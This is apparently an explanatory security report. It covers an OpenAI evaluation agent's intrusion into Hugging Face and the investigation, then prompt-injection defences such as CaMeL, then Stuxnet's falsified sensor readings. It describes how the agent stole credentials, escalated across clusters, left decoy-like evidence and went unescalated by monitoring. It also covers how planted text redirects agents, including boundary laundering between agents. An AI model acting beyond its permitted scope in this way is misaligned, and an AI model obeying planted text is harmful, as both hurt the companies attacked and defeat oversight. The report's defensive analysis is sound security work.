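The timeline starts on 9 July, and the intruding agent spent most of the first two days preparing and doing reconnaissance. Nearly half of its roughly 17,600 recorded actions came on Saturday 11 July, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That evening it spread from one machine to several groups of machines in less than three hours.

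The breach started in a worker, a program that automatically processes the datasets people upload. Because Hugging Face accepts datasets from strangers, the worker should have treated them purely as data. A malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses, one that exposed the worker's own files and another that let the agent run code. Hugging Face had a list restricting which web addresses a dataset could point to, but it did not cover files already on the worker. Those files included secrets and tokens, which gave the agent its first credentials.

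The worker ran in a container, which is meant to separate a program from the computer that hosts it, called a node. But containers could reach the cloud service that issues each node's temporary credentials, and the agent could use these to pose as the node and request more tokens. By 19:53 UTC the agent had full control of the node, and it established itself on eleven nodes in all.

Hugging Face groups its nodes into clusters, and an intruder in one cluster should not have been able to control another. But an internal service used one credential to connect to several clusters, and a setup mistake had given that credential full administrator rights. At 22:43 the agent used it to become an administrator of several clusters, so any segmentation between them did little to contain the agent.

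Other stolen credentials gave the agent access to Hugging Face's private network, which runs on Tailscale software, and write access to internal code on GitHub, where it proposed a change to see how the automated checks would respond. It also found the key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens, so it could make valid tokens. Cancelling stolen tokens had closed the Drift intruders' route into Salesforce, but it would not have been enough here, because the agent could have made more until Hugging Face replaced the signing key.

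After the first step, the agent relied mostly on valid credentials with too much access. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reaches the same conclusion and recommends familiar remedies, mainly least privilege and short-lived credentials.

The known damage was small for an intruder with this much access. According to the timeline summary reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets related to cybersecurity tests. The agent also read records of search queries. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to its code, and its network records showed no bulk copying from an internal database the agent had read. Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a lack of bulk copying in the logs the company reviewed doesn't prove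 that nothing left the network.

### The alert that did not reach anyone in time

Hugging Face's monitoring uses a language model to separate signs of a real attack from the daily noise in its telemetry. According to the 16 July disclosure, this system found the intrusion by connecting several signals.

The later timeline adds that the system did not alert the staff on call. According to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), several layers of monitoring detected signals and an AI agent connected them, but the system rated their severity too low. noze interprets the timeline to mean that the signals were not connected. That is probably a misreading, because Hugging Face's first disclosure and ZenML's summary both state that the AI connected them.

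The two accounts are therefore compatible. The AI recognised an attack, but nobody was told urgently enough to act on it. The first disclosure contained a hint of this. The agent had reached the clusters on a Saturday night, and one of the company's listed improvements was that a severe signal would now page someone within minutes, "any day of the week".

ZenML says the missed alert delayed the response but doesn't say by how long. The agent's last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut its network access and almost 40 hours after it had become an administrator of several clusters. The team would have needed some of that time anyway to find out how the agent was getting in. But a call on Saturday night might have prevented much of what the agent did on Sunday, when it took nearly 3,900 more actions, exploring the internal network and getting into the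 company's code.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, examines the response in more detail in *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which draws on a first-hand account from Hugging Face's team. Rob T. Lee, a co-author, writes for the training organisation SANS that each of the agent's early probes looked too minor to escalate. The alliance's recommendations include detection that connects activity across systems, but Hugging Face apparently had this already, so the advice would not have fixed the missed alert.

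Its suggestion to plant fake credentials is more useful here. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a fake credential, so a simple rule can wake someone whenever one is used, without a model having to judge how serious the event is. Lee says agents can't easily tell fake credentials from real ones. This agent collected and tried many credentials, so it would have had plenty of chances to pick up a fake one.

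Even with the delay, Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials its models had used, Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

### Reconstructing 17,000 events

Much of the evidence came from the intruding agent. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face's staff recovered some of the agent's logs from an outside machine it had been using as a base. They compared these with Hugging Face's system records, which gave them a partly independent check on what the agent had recorded about itself.

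The team then ran AI analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents built a timeline, extracted signs of the intrusion that staff could look for elsewhere, listed the credentials the intruder touched and separated real effects from decoys. Most of the intruder's attempts had failed, so the few that mattered were hard to find. The company calls it impractical to reconstruct the actions by hand, in a passage of the timeline quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*.

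Hugging Face estimates that the agents did in hours what would usually take days, though nobody did the same work by hand for comparison. The estimate is plausible for a first version of the timeline, since a model can read thousands of log entries far faster than an analyst. But the detailed timeline came out eleven days after the first disclosure, so the whole investigation probably took much longer than a few hours.

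The search for stolen credentials is better evidence that the agents were useful. The intruder had disguised some of the data it collected, and a simple scan of the logs found only about a quarter of the secrets that the team eventually recovered. With a model's help, the team worked out the disguise and found the rest. A company that doesn't know a password was stolen may leave it in use. Staff can check the result fairly easily by comparing a recovered password with the ones their systems use.

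### Decoys that may not have been deliberate

Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which republishes The Register's report on the post-mortem, describes a messier investigation than the first disclosure, where the analysis agents seem able to separate real effects cleanly from decoys. The intruder had left code from cybersecurity exercises across the network, and Hugging Face's staff struggled to tell it from real rootkits, malicious programs that hide deep in a computer's operating system. The logs also contained thousands of lines of incoherent text, and the intruder sometimes repeated steps that had already worked.

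Lee's article describes an attacker that fabricated evidence "without meaning to", although the word "decoy" suggests an attempt to mislead. The intention makes little difference to an investigator. If an intruding agent's notes describe a theft that never happened, an investigating agent that relies on those notes will report it as real. Comparing the notes with the company's own system records can catch some of these errors, unless the intruder has altered those records too.

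When the team could not tell whether a system was clean, they rebuilt it, replacing about a third of Hugging Face's infrastructure from clean copies. This was expensive, and some of the systems may have been fine, but it worked even if the AI agents or the human analysts had misread the evidence. The check on Hugging Face's published software was similarly robust because staff compared the packages' digital fingerprints with the expected values and didn't have to interpret the intruder's logs.

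### Why the hosted models refused

The team first tried hosted models, which run on their providers' servers. ZenML identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. To reconstruct the attack, the team had to submit large amounts of real attack code and commands, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face complained that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

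As in the Nx attack, the wording of a request was poor evidence of who had sent it. An attacker who wanted to improve a piece of code might submit it with the same question a security analyst would ask about it.

Anthropic rereleased its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models with stronger protections against cyberattacks, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect potentially harmful requests. In a statement of 30 June quoted by The Stack, the company said it had deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless. The refusals at Hugging Face may therefore have been the safeguards working as Anthropic intended, even though they hindered a defender.

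Safeguards also burdened the two sides unequally, since OpenAI had reduced them on the intruding models for its evaluation. Hugging Face nevertheless said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. If a model helped anyone who claimed to be responding to an attack, attackers would quickly learn to make that claim.

Providers can instead check who a customer is before an emergency. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* describes two such schemes, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which give approved security staff help that the providers would otherwise restrict. People can check an applicant's employer and job, which a model can't do from the text of a request. But a company has to apply before it needs the help, and an approved account would be valuable to a thief.

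### Running a model inside the company

Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The team ran a compressed version on Hugging Face's own infrastructure, where no outside provider could block the work. According to Fortune (2026), this decision attracted more attention than the attack.

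Hugging Face recommends that other companies choose and test such a model before they have an incident. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) agrees, and says companies should treat the model like an incident response firm on retainer. This advice seems sensible for large companies, but Hugging Face was unusually well placed to follow it because, as Tech Trenches points out, it already had the hardware and employed engineers who run models for a living. Most companies would also find it harder to connect a model to their logs, alerts and accounts than to obtain the hardware. A small office would probably do better to arrange verified access to a hosted model, or hire a firm that already has a suitable system.

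Running the model internally also protected confidential information. The logs contained attack data and referred to working credentials. Sending them to a hosted model would have given both to another company, much as Cloudflare's customers had exposed their tokens by pasting them into support requests. Hugging Face says none of this material left its environment when it used GLM-5.2.

That assurance applies only to the work done with GLM-5.2. The team had already sent requests to hosted models, and the providers received those requests, including any they refused. Hugging Face didn't say in its disclosure whether the requests included credentials. Removing credentials from the logs first would have been sensible, but a simple filter would probably have missed many because the intruder had disguised them.

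Running a model inside a compromised network is risky because an intruder who controls the model's machine could alter the evidence it reads or the answers it gives. The safest arrangement would be a newly built machine that holds copies of the logs, accepts no connections from the affected clusters and uses none of their credentials. Hugging Face says in its disclosure that it ran GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure, but doesn't describe how it separated that infrastructure from the clusters under investigation.

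### What protected the investigators from the intruder's text

The investigating agents had to read thousands of lines that the intruder had written. Hugging Face's disclosure and the summaries of the timeline by ZenML and noze describe no safeguards against misleading text, though the team may have had some. None of these accounts reports that the intruder tried to manipulate the agents or that its text misled them, but a successful deception could be hard to notice from the agents' own report.

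Others have deliberately tried to deceive AI analysts. Tech Trenches recounts that in June 2025 the security company Check Point examined a malicious program containing an instruction for any model analysing it to report it as safe. Both models that Check Point tried ignored the instruction. Cloudflare's researchers later tested seven models with hidden comments in code and found that subtle deception was more dangerous than blatant deception, as it was with the misleading logs in AIOpsDoom. When they planted more than a thousand comments, some of the models treated them as suspicious and detected the malicious code about as often as they had without any comments.

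An investigating agent can do more damage if it is also allowed to respond to the attack. OpenSec, a test published in February 2026, put incident-response agents in simulated attacks that included prompt injection. GPT-5.2 acted before it had gathered evidence. It took steps to contain the attack in every run, with a false-positive rate of 82.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took such steps in 62.5% of runs, with a false-positive rate of 45%. All four models tested correctly identified the real threat when they acted, but they also acted against things that were not threats. In a real company, this could mean cutting off healthy servers during an emergency.

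People seem to have made the most disruptive decisions. ZenML says the security team shut down the vulnerable part of the data-processing system and cut internal network access. Hugging Face doesn't say in its disclosure whether the agents had permission to take such steps themselves.

The Cloud Security Alliance recommends using AI to filter out invented evidence before it reaches an analyst. This would save a lot of time with logs like these, but an intruder who knew about the filter could try to make real evidence look invented. A company that uses such a filter should keep the original records and have analysts check a sample of what it removed. The alliance also recommends rebuilding systems from clean copies instead of reconstructing doubtful events, which avoids this problem.

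### The changes Hugging Face made

Hugging Face fixed both weaknesses that had let the malicious dataset take over the worker. It also blocked all containers from reaching the cloud service that gives nodes their credentials, which makes it harder for an intruder on a worker to pose as the node. Each cluster now has credentials that work only there. This last change would probably have limited the intrusion most, because controlling one cluster would not have given the intruder control of the others.

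The company replaced its tokens and keys, including those for clusters the agent had not directly accessed. Where it could, it moved to workload identity, in which a program proves what it is and receives a short-lived credential instead of storing a long-lived one. It also added alerts for tokens used from unexpected places, much as Cloudflare had recommended after the Drift theft.

### Tailscale's stolen network key

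Tailscale published its own account of the intrusion on 31 July. By the time the agent reached Tailscale's software, it had full control of a node and had read a store of 136 keys. One was a reusable key for adding machines to Hugging Face's private network for automated software testing. Tailscale says the agent used it to add 181 machines. noze gives the same number but describes them as machines the agent could reach. Tailscale's version seems more likely, since the company knows its own product and the key was for adding machines.

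Tailscale found no flaw in its software, yet said it should have been able to prevent this use of the key. It sells its product as a zero trust network, which is supposed to stop lateral movement. But the reusable key worked for whoever held it, so the network accepted the agent's machines as if they belonged to the testing system. Workload identity would have been safer here too, because the testing system would have had to prove its identity each time it added a machine, and the agent would have had no reusable key to steal.

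Tailscale also asks why anyone could read 136 long-lived keys in one place, and suggests two alternatives. A company can keep its long-lived keys in a vault that gives programs only short-lived credentials, though Tailscale admits that this takes so much work that many companies don't do it. A company can also send requests through a proxy that adds the credential on the way, like the separate service that could keep a coding assistant's keys off an infected laptop. Tailscale has a commercial interest in the second suggestion because it had recently bought a company that makes such a proxy. It says most of its customers had not yet looked at the product.

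## Keeping untrusted data from choosing an agent's actions: CaMeL

The AI agents that investigated the Hugging Face breach had to read thousands of lines that the intruder had written. The two main ways to protect an agent in that position are to train the model to ignore instructions in what it reads and to build the surrounding software so that this material can't determine which tools the agent uses. Training has improved quickly, but persistent attackers still succeed some of the time. CaMeL, a design from 2025, takes the software approach. It gives a much firmer guarantee about which actions an agent can take, but the agent can still act on false information, and CaMeL handles some common tasks badly.

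### Training models to ignore injected text

OpenAI trains its models to resist prompt injections invented by an AI system called GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted 96.23%. Sol failed far less often against direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports a failure rate of about 0.05% for those attacks.

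Attacks succeeded more often in an outside test by the security firm Gray Swan, which used 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 arenas, covering coding, computer use and other tools. Averaged over the harmful actions tested, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the per-attempt success rate from OpenAI's own test, Astra's figure would have been only about 3%, so Gray Swan's attacks were probably stronger.

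Anthropic's models do better on Gray Swan's test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios, though this was in Anthropic's own software. In September 2026, Anthropic called the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on the outside benchmark. The two companies may have used different attacks and safeguards, so the 2.0% and 8.5% figures are only roughly comparable.

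The comparable figure for Google comes from an earlier Gray Swan test. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* lists Gemini 3 Pro among the models with attack rates as high as 92% in that test. Gemini 4 ignored all the planted instructions in Canale's experiment with security alerts, but the experiment was small and tested only one kind of work.

Repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed. Against Opus 4.5, a strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. An intruder who controls a printer may get a hundred attempts in just over four days if an agent reads the printer's log every hour.

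As TechRepublic points out, these percentages measure successful attacks in test environments. They are not the chance that a company will suffer a break-in.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks can show that a defence stops those attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and change the attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues let attackers adapt to defences that had done well on fixed tests, tailoring the attacks to each one, and most of the defences failed.

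*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) cites a large public competition, reported in March 2026, in which attackers had some success against every leading model tested. In the paper's own experiment, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any added defence. The researchers warn that this may reflect the attacks in the benchmark rather than general resistance. Gray Swan's results support that warning, since GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, still had a failure rate of 27.0%.

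Training against GPT-Red is partly a response to this problem, because an automated attacker can look for new weaknesses as the model improves. The gain from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra suggests the training helps. But the attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark date from April 2026 or earlier, before Astra's release, so they don't show how well Astra would resist attackers who had time to study it. The Decoder reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

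### A program written before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, building on a proposal that Simon Willison made in 2023. An ordinary agent chooses each action after reading everything its tools have returned so far. CaMeL makes the choice earlier and divides the work between two models:

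1. A planner receives the user's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of the language Python, that sets out which tools to call, in what order and under what conditions.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores what they return without showing it to the planner.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, such as a date in an email, it passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, in a form that the program has specified.
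4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. A new value made from several old ones carries their labels too.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the relevant policies. These are small pieces of code that look at the tool, the values it is about to receive and their labels, and then allow or refuse the call.

CaMeL calls the labels "capabilities", but they describe data, unlike Hardy's tokens, which gave a program permission to use a particular file. Following data through a program in this way is called information-flow control, an idea from the 1970s.

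The division between the two models stops planted text from adding a tool call, but planted text can still change the data that a planned call uses. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up Bob's email address in a group chat and sends him a message. If an attacker has posted a false address in the chat, the message goes to the attacker, even though the planner chose the right tools in the right order. The labels are meant to prevent this by letting a policy refuse to send a message to an address that came from an untrusted source.

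### The camera and the repair ticket

Suppose the employee in the example office asks an agent to read the security camera's status page and open a repair ticket if the camera has a fault. The agent can also read the contracts folder and send email. An intruder controls the camera and can put anything on the page.

The planner writes a three-step program from the request alone. The program first fetches the status page. It then has the quarantined model check whether the page reports a fault and, if so, describe it in one sentence. If there is a fault, the program opens a ticket in the repairs queue with the camera's name and the description.

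If the page contains text asking for the contracts, an ordinary agent might treat that as part of its task and fetch them. Under CaMeL, the planner finished writing the program before the interpreter fetched the page, and the program has no step that opens a folder or sends an email. The quarantined model reads the text and might be misled by it, but it can't take either action itself. Rewriting the text to be more persuasive wouldn't change this.

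The labels limit what the intruder can do with the ticket. Nikolaou and colleagues rank sources in four levels, from most to least trusted: values the planner wrote into the program, the user's request, outside tools, and the quarantined model. A value made from several sources gets the lowest of their levels. The name of the repairs queue has the highest level, and the camera's name, which the employee supplied, has the second highest. The description has the lowest level, as does any text that combines it with the camera's name.

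A sensible policy would allow low-level text in the body of the ticket but not in the recipient field. If the planner had written a program that took the repair firm's address from the status page, this policy would block the ticket. The employee would have to supply the address or get it from a source the intruder doesn't control.

CaMeL does not stop a false status from reaching the ticket. The intruder can make the page report a broken lens on a working camera. The quarantined model correctly extracts the false status, every policy allows the ticket, the program opens it, and a technician makes a wasted visit. The intruder could also make the page report a normal status after the camera has stopped recording, and then the program opens no ticket. In both cases the agent has done what its program required, and only evidence from outside the camera could reveal the mistake.

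The description may also include the intruder's words, which the technician would read without the protection of a quarantine. The office could reduce this risk by making the quarantined model choose from a short list of faults, such as "no picture" or "no power", instead of writing a sentence, but the technician would then get less detail about real faults. It would be easier to show the label on the ticket, so that the technician knows the camera was the only source for the claim.

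### What the guarantee covers

Peters-Gill and colleagues define CaMeL's main guarantee as control-flow integrity, a term from software security. An agent has this property if its tool calls stay within a plan fixed by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can determine which of the plan's branches the agent follows, but can't add a new one.

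How much protection this gives depends on what the branches do. In the camera example, the intruder can only choose whether the agent files a ticket. If the employee had asked the agent to disconnect any device that reported a fault, the intruder could get the camera disconnected by making it report one. Whoever controls a condition can trigger the actions the planner wrote into its branches, including destructive ones. This is called branch steering, and the guarantee does not prevent it.

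The policies add a second guarantee by limiting which data can go into which tool call, but somebody has to write them, and a policy protects only the fields its author thought of. With no policies, CaMeL still prevents planted text from adding steps to a program, but it would let the message to Bob go to the attacker's address.

The policy writer must also decide which tools to trust. Nikolaou and colleagues state that their system, like CaMeL, assumes that the prompts and the output of some tools can be trusted. An office that trusted the output of its own devices because they are on the internal network would repeat the mistake of perimeter security inside the agent, since text from the compromised camera would pass every check meant for untrusted data.

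CaMeL also assumes that the request is really the user's. If an employee copies the camera's status page into the request, the planner reads the intruder's text. The same problem arises if an intruder can alter a tool's description, because the planner reads it before writing the program.

The computer that runs the interpreter must also be uncompromised. On a laptop infected with malware like that in the Nx attack, an intruder could change the program after the planner had written it, remove the labels or call the tools directly. CaMeL also would not have stopped the thieves who used Drift's tokens. It is designed for an uncompromised agent that has to read from a source that may be compromised.

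Even then, the software that tracks labels can have gaps. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found one in how CaMeL handles conditions. Suppose a program sets a ticket's priority to normal, then changes it to urgent if the camera reports a fault. If the camera reports none, the priority stays at normal and keeps its trusted label, even though the camera's page determined the outcome. A single yes-or-no answer reveals very little, and most systems for tracking information allow a leak that small. But CaMeL can retry a program after a failure, and the pattern of failures over several attempts can reveal more.

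### Results and costs

Defences like CaMeL are usually tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in four settings: an office workspace, the chat service Slack, banking and travel. On AgentDojo, CaMeL was much more secure than three lighter defences: one that limited the agent's tools, one that marked untrusted text, and one that repeated the user's request after that text. Agents completed fewer tasks with CaMeL, but the drop was fairly modest.

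In 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents, in which a coordinating agent receives the request and assigns parts of it to specialists. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded without CaMeL, with CaMeL protecting each agent separately, and with multi-CaMeL, their extension that also protects messages between agents.

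| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement in the average comes from two old models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Flash Lite's low figure probably reflects limited ability rather than good judgement. Without CaMeL, it completed only 28% of the harmless tasks, and a model that often fails at the user's task is likely to fail at the attacker's too.

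This benchmark therefore shows little benefit from CaMeL for a company using a recent model. The stronger argument for CaMeL is that its protection doesn't depend on which attacks the testers included. All 949 attacks failed against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL, but that result covers only those attacks. CaMeL's design gives a reason to expect other attacks to fail too, provided that the interpreter works and the assumptions hold.

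The drop in performance is easier to see on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about managing industrial equipment. On the 112 tasks that were possible to complete, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points, or roughly one task in seven. A company would notice a loss of that size, though it may keep shrinking because stronger models seem better at planning without seeing the data.

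CaMeL also needs fuller descriptions of its tools. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and work out its layout, but CaMeL's planner has to write code to handle the output before the tool runs. In both benchmarks, the CaMeL team had to add a description of what each tool returns. They consider this a modest, one-time job for a given set of tools. It would be harder in an office with devices from a dozen manufacturers, especially if updates change the devices' status pages.

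### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

Most of the tasks that failed under CaMeL failed because the program was fixed too early. Sometimes the need for another action became clear only after a tool returned its result. An ordinary agent can then call another tool, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the branches its planner wrote into the program beforehand.

This is a serious limitation for troubleshooting. If the employee asks why scans keep failing, the printer's log might point to a full disk, a changed password or a broken network cable, and each would call for a different next step. The planner could write a branch for each of these causes, but it can't do so for unexpected ones, which are a large part of why people want an agent for this work.

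The operations agents in the AIOpsDoom experiment had this kind of job. Under CaMeL, a planner might let such an agent choose between restarting a program and restoring an earlier version. Limiting the agent to these options would have the same strengths and weaknesses as the fixed list of actions that Koutidis and colleagues proposed, except that the planner would write a new list for each request.

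Some users ask the agent to follow instructions it reads, such as the tasks in a colleague's email. This requires outside text to choose the agent's actions, which CaMeL prevents. The agent could ask the user to approve each task, but the user would then be doing part of the work, and might approve a task without noticing that an intruder had added it.

CaMeL can also make an agent less likely to notice ordinary mistakes. In several AssetOpsBench tasks, a specialist agent couldn't find data for the exact machine or dates requested and returned data for something similar. The program didn't check for this, so it continued with the wrong data. An agent that read the reply before deciding what to do might have noticed. No attacker was involved in these tasks, but an intruder could exploit the same weakness by making one source unavailable if they knew which source the agent would get instead.

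### When one agent gives instructions to another

When each agent used CaMeL, the few attacks that succeeded all crossed from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering and demonstrated it with three agents running GPT-5.2. The user asked the coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details. One specialist agent fetched the details from a database that contained planted text, and another sent the message.

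CaMeL worked as designed in the first two agents. Neither planner saw the planted text, and neither program changed. But the coordinating agent put the summary, which included the planted text, into its instruction to the agent that sent messages. That agent treated the whole instruction as coming from its user, so its planner read the planted text and added a step that sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

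The office camera could cause a similar problem. Suppose a second agent reads new repair tickets and books technicians. If it treats the text of each ticket as a request, its planner will read a description that came from the camera. The guarantee still holds for the first agent, and it holds for the second if the ticket's text counts as the user's request. This is another confused deputy problem, because the text gained authority by passing through the ticketing system.

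Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. Their proof covers systems in which one agent calls another as a tool and at least one agent can read untrusted data. If the agents are flexible enough to look something up and then use the answer in a request, some user instruction will let untrusted data change another agent's plan. Protecting each agent separately still stops some attacks. In one test, an attack that used planted text to try to make a database agent open private records failed in all five trials.

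Multi-CaMeL closes the gap by dividing each message between agents into an instruction and a set of attached values. The receiving agent's planner gets the instruction but not the values. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on tool output, and the values keep their labels when sent. In the office, the first agent would ask the second to book a repair using the attached description, and the second agent's planner would never receive the description's text. A ticketing system that stores only text would lose this separation, so it would have to store the labels as well.

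This extra protection lowered performance on AssetOpsBench by an average of 3.2 percentage points, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. The guarantee applies only when agents form a hierarchy in which each takes instructions from a single agent above it. It doesn't yet cover agents that talk to each other as equals or share memory, where it can be unclear who counts as the user.

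### Checking the whole plan

CaMeL's policies examine one tool call at a time, as it is about to happen. That suits a rule such as "never send a ticket to an address from an untrusted source", but not a rule about the whole job. Nikolaou and colleagues designed CaMeLoT to add such rules and check them before the program calls any tools. Two of their examples come from a security team that uses agents to handle alerts:

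- Always(isolated(host) ⇒ IR_approval(host, isolation)): no agent may cut a computer off from the network without approval from the incident response team.
- Always(open(ticket) ⇒ Eventually(closed(ticket))): every ticket that an agent opens must eventually be closed.

CaMeLoT maps every path the planner's program could take, and a standard checking program searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the planner receives a description of that path and tries to repair the program, for example by adding a request for approval before the step that disconnects a computer. Under CaMeL alone, the agent might spend a long time analysing an alert before discovering that a policy forbids the last step.

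The map is a simplification, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe program. It also checks only that the program asks for approval or closes the ticket, not whether closing it was right. But it helps against branch steering, because the camera's owner could require a person's approval on every path that disconnects a device. The intruder could still trigger the request, but couldn't disconnect the device without that approval.

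### Keeping the labels attached

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes three other designs that use labels without copying all of CaMeL. FIDES labels messages and tool output for both trustworthiness and confidentiality, and can hide sensitive output from the model. FLOWSEAL concentrates on confidentiality and intercepts tool calls that would leak data. RTBAS uses models to work out what a tool call depends on, and it stopped all targeted attacks in AgentDojo while completing slightly fewer tasks. Using a model for this may be more flexible than using a fixed program, but it also gives attackers another model to deceive.

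Labels are harder to maintain when an agent works for hours or days. Such an agent regularly summarises its earlier work or stores facts in long-term memory, and labels can be lost when it does. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, combining stored memories preserved a claim but dropped the limits on how far to trust its source in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. An agent could then remember that the camera was working but not that the camera was the only source for this. Storing a label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

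Labels can also spread too far. If a summary combines fifty trusted messages with one line from the camera, a cautious system will label the whole summary as untrusted. Policies will then block actions that have nothing to do with the camera, and staff may be tempted to weaken those policies. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately or leaving untrusted output out of the summary.

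The label also has to come from software outside the intruder's control. In another study they cite, a simple check relied on statements about the source in the tool output itself, and a single planted line defeated it in most of the runs it should have flagged. Linking each result to the tool call that produced it fixed the problem. For the office camera, this method would correctly label the status page as coming from the camera's address, but the label would not change when the intruder took over the camera.

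## Devices that report false readings: Stuxnet, cross-checks and attestation

Stuxnet, malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best-documented case of compromised equipment reporting normal readings during an attack. Provenance labels like CaMeL's would not have exposed it, because the readings came from the plant's own controllers. An agent that acts on device readings needs a way to check whether they are true. It can compare readings from several devices, which works unless the devices share a flaw. It can also require attestation that a device is running approved software, but that software may be exploited later or receive a false signal.

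### What the operators at Natanz saw

The plant enriched uranium in thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges. Industrial computers called controllers read the sensors and worked the valves, while operators watched the process on screens in a control room. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) analyses two versions of Stuxnet that attacked the centrifuges in different ways.

The earlier version of Stuxnet, which somebody submitted to a public malware-scanning service in 2007, raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges. It first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop throughout the attack. The operators' screens and the alarm software both received the old readings, so neither gave any sign of trouble.

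The plant's operators, alarms and automatic system for protecting the centrifuges all depended on controllers that the malware had taken over, so they were not independent checks. The plant also had other pressure sensors that would have set off an alarm, but Langner explains that the attackers could falsify their readings in the same way because the sensors were the same products and used the same logic.

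The later version, discovered in 2010, changed the centrifuges' speed and stopped the controller's normal program from running. Any screen that displayed the speed would have kept showing the last value from before the attack. The speed is normally constant, so a frozen number would have looked right. Many accounts say that this version replayed old readings, as the earlier one did, but Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. Even with the display frozen, staff might have heard at least 164 centrifuges slow almost to a stop and speed up again, if they had taken off their protective headsets. The sound was independent evidence because it didn't pass through a controller.

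It is unclear how much damage Stuxnet did. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* describes a major problem between November 2009 and late January 2010 that directly affected at least 11 cascades, or groups of connected centrifuges. Langner cautions that the problems inspectors reported in 2009 could have had another cause. Up to a tenth of the plant's centrifuges failed each year anyway, so extra breakages were hard to interpret, and an agent trained on the plant's records would have learned that broken centrifuges were normal.

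Perimeter security would have done little against the earlier version of Stuxnet, which had to arrive on an engineer's computer or a USB stick. Langner thinks that people who emphasized air gaps (keeping a plant's network disconnected from others) after Stuxnet failed to understand the attack.

An AI agent connected to the control-room data would have received the same repeating 21 seconds of readings as the operators. Real pressure readings vary slightly, so a simple program that looked for exact repetition might have caught the loop. That program would not catch false readings that didn't repeat exactly, and a more capable model could not recover the true pressure from data that didn't contain it.

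### Taking the middle reading

Suppose the example office lets its agent shut down the file server if the room gets too hot. If the room has only one temperature sensor, an intruder who controls it can trigger a shutdown at will. Adding a second sensor lets the agent compare readings, and if they disagree, it can tell that at least one is wrong but not which.

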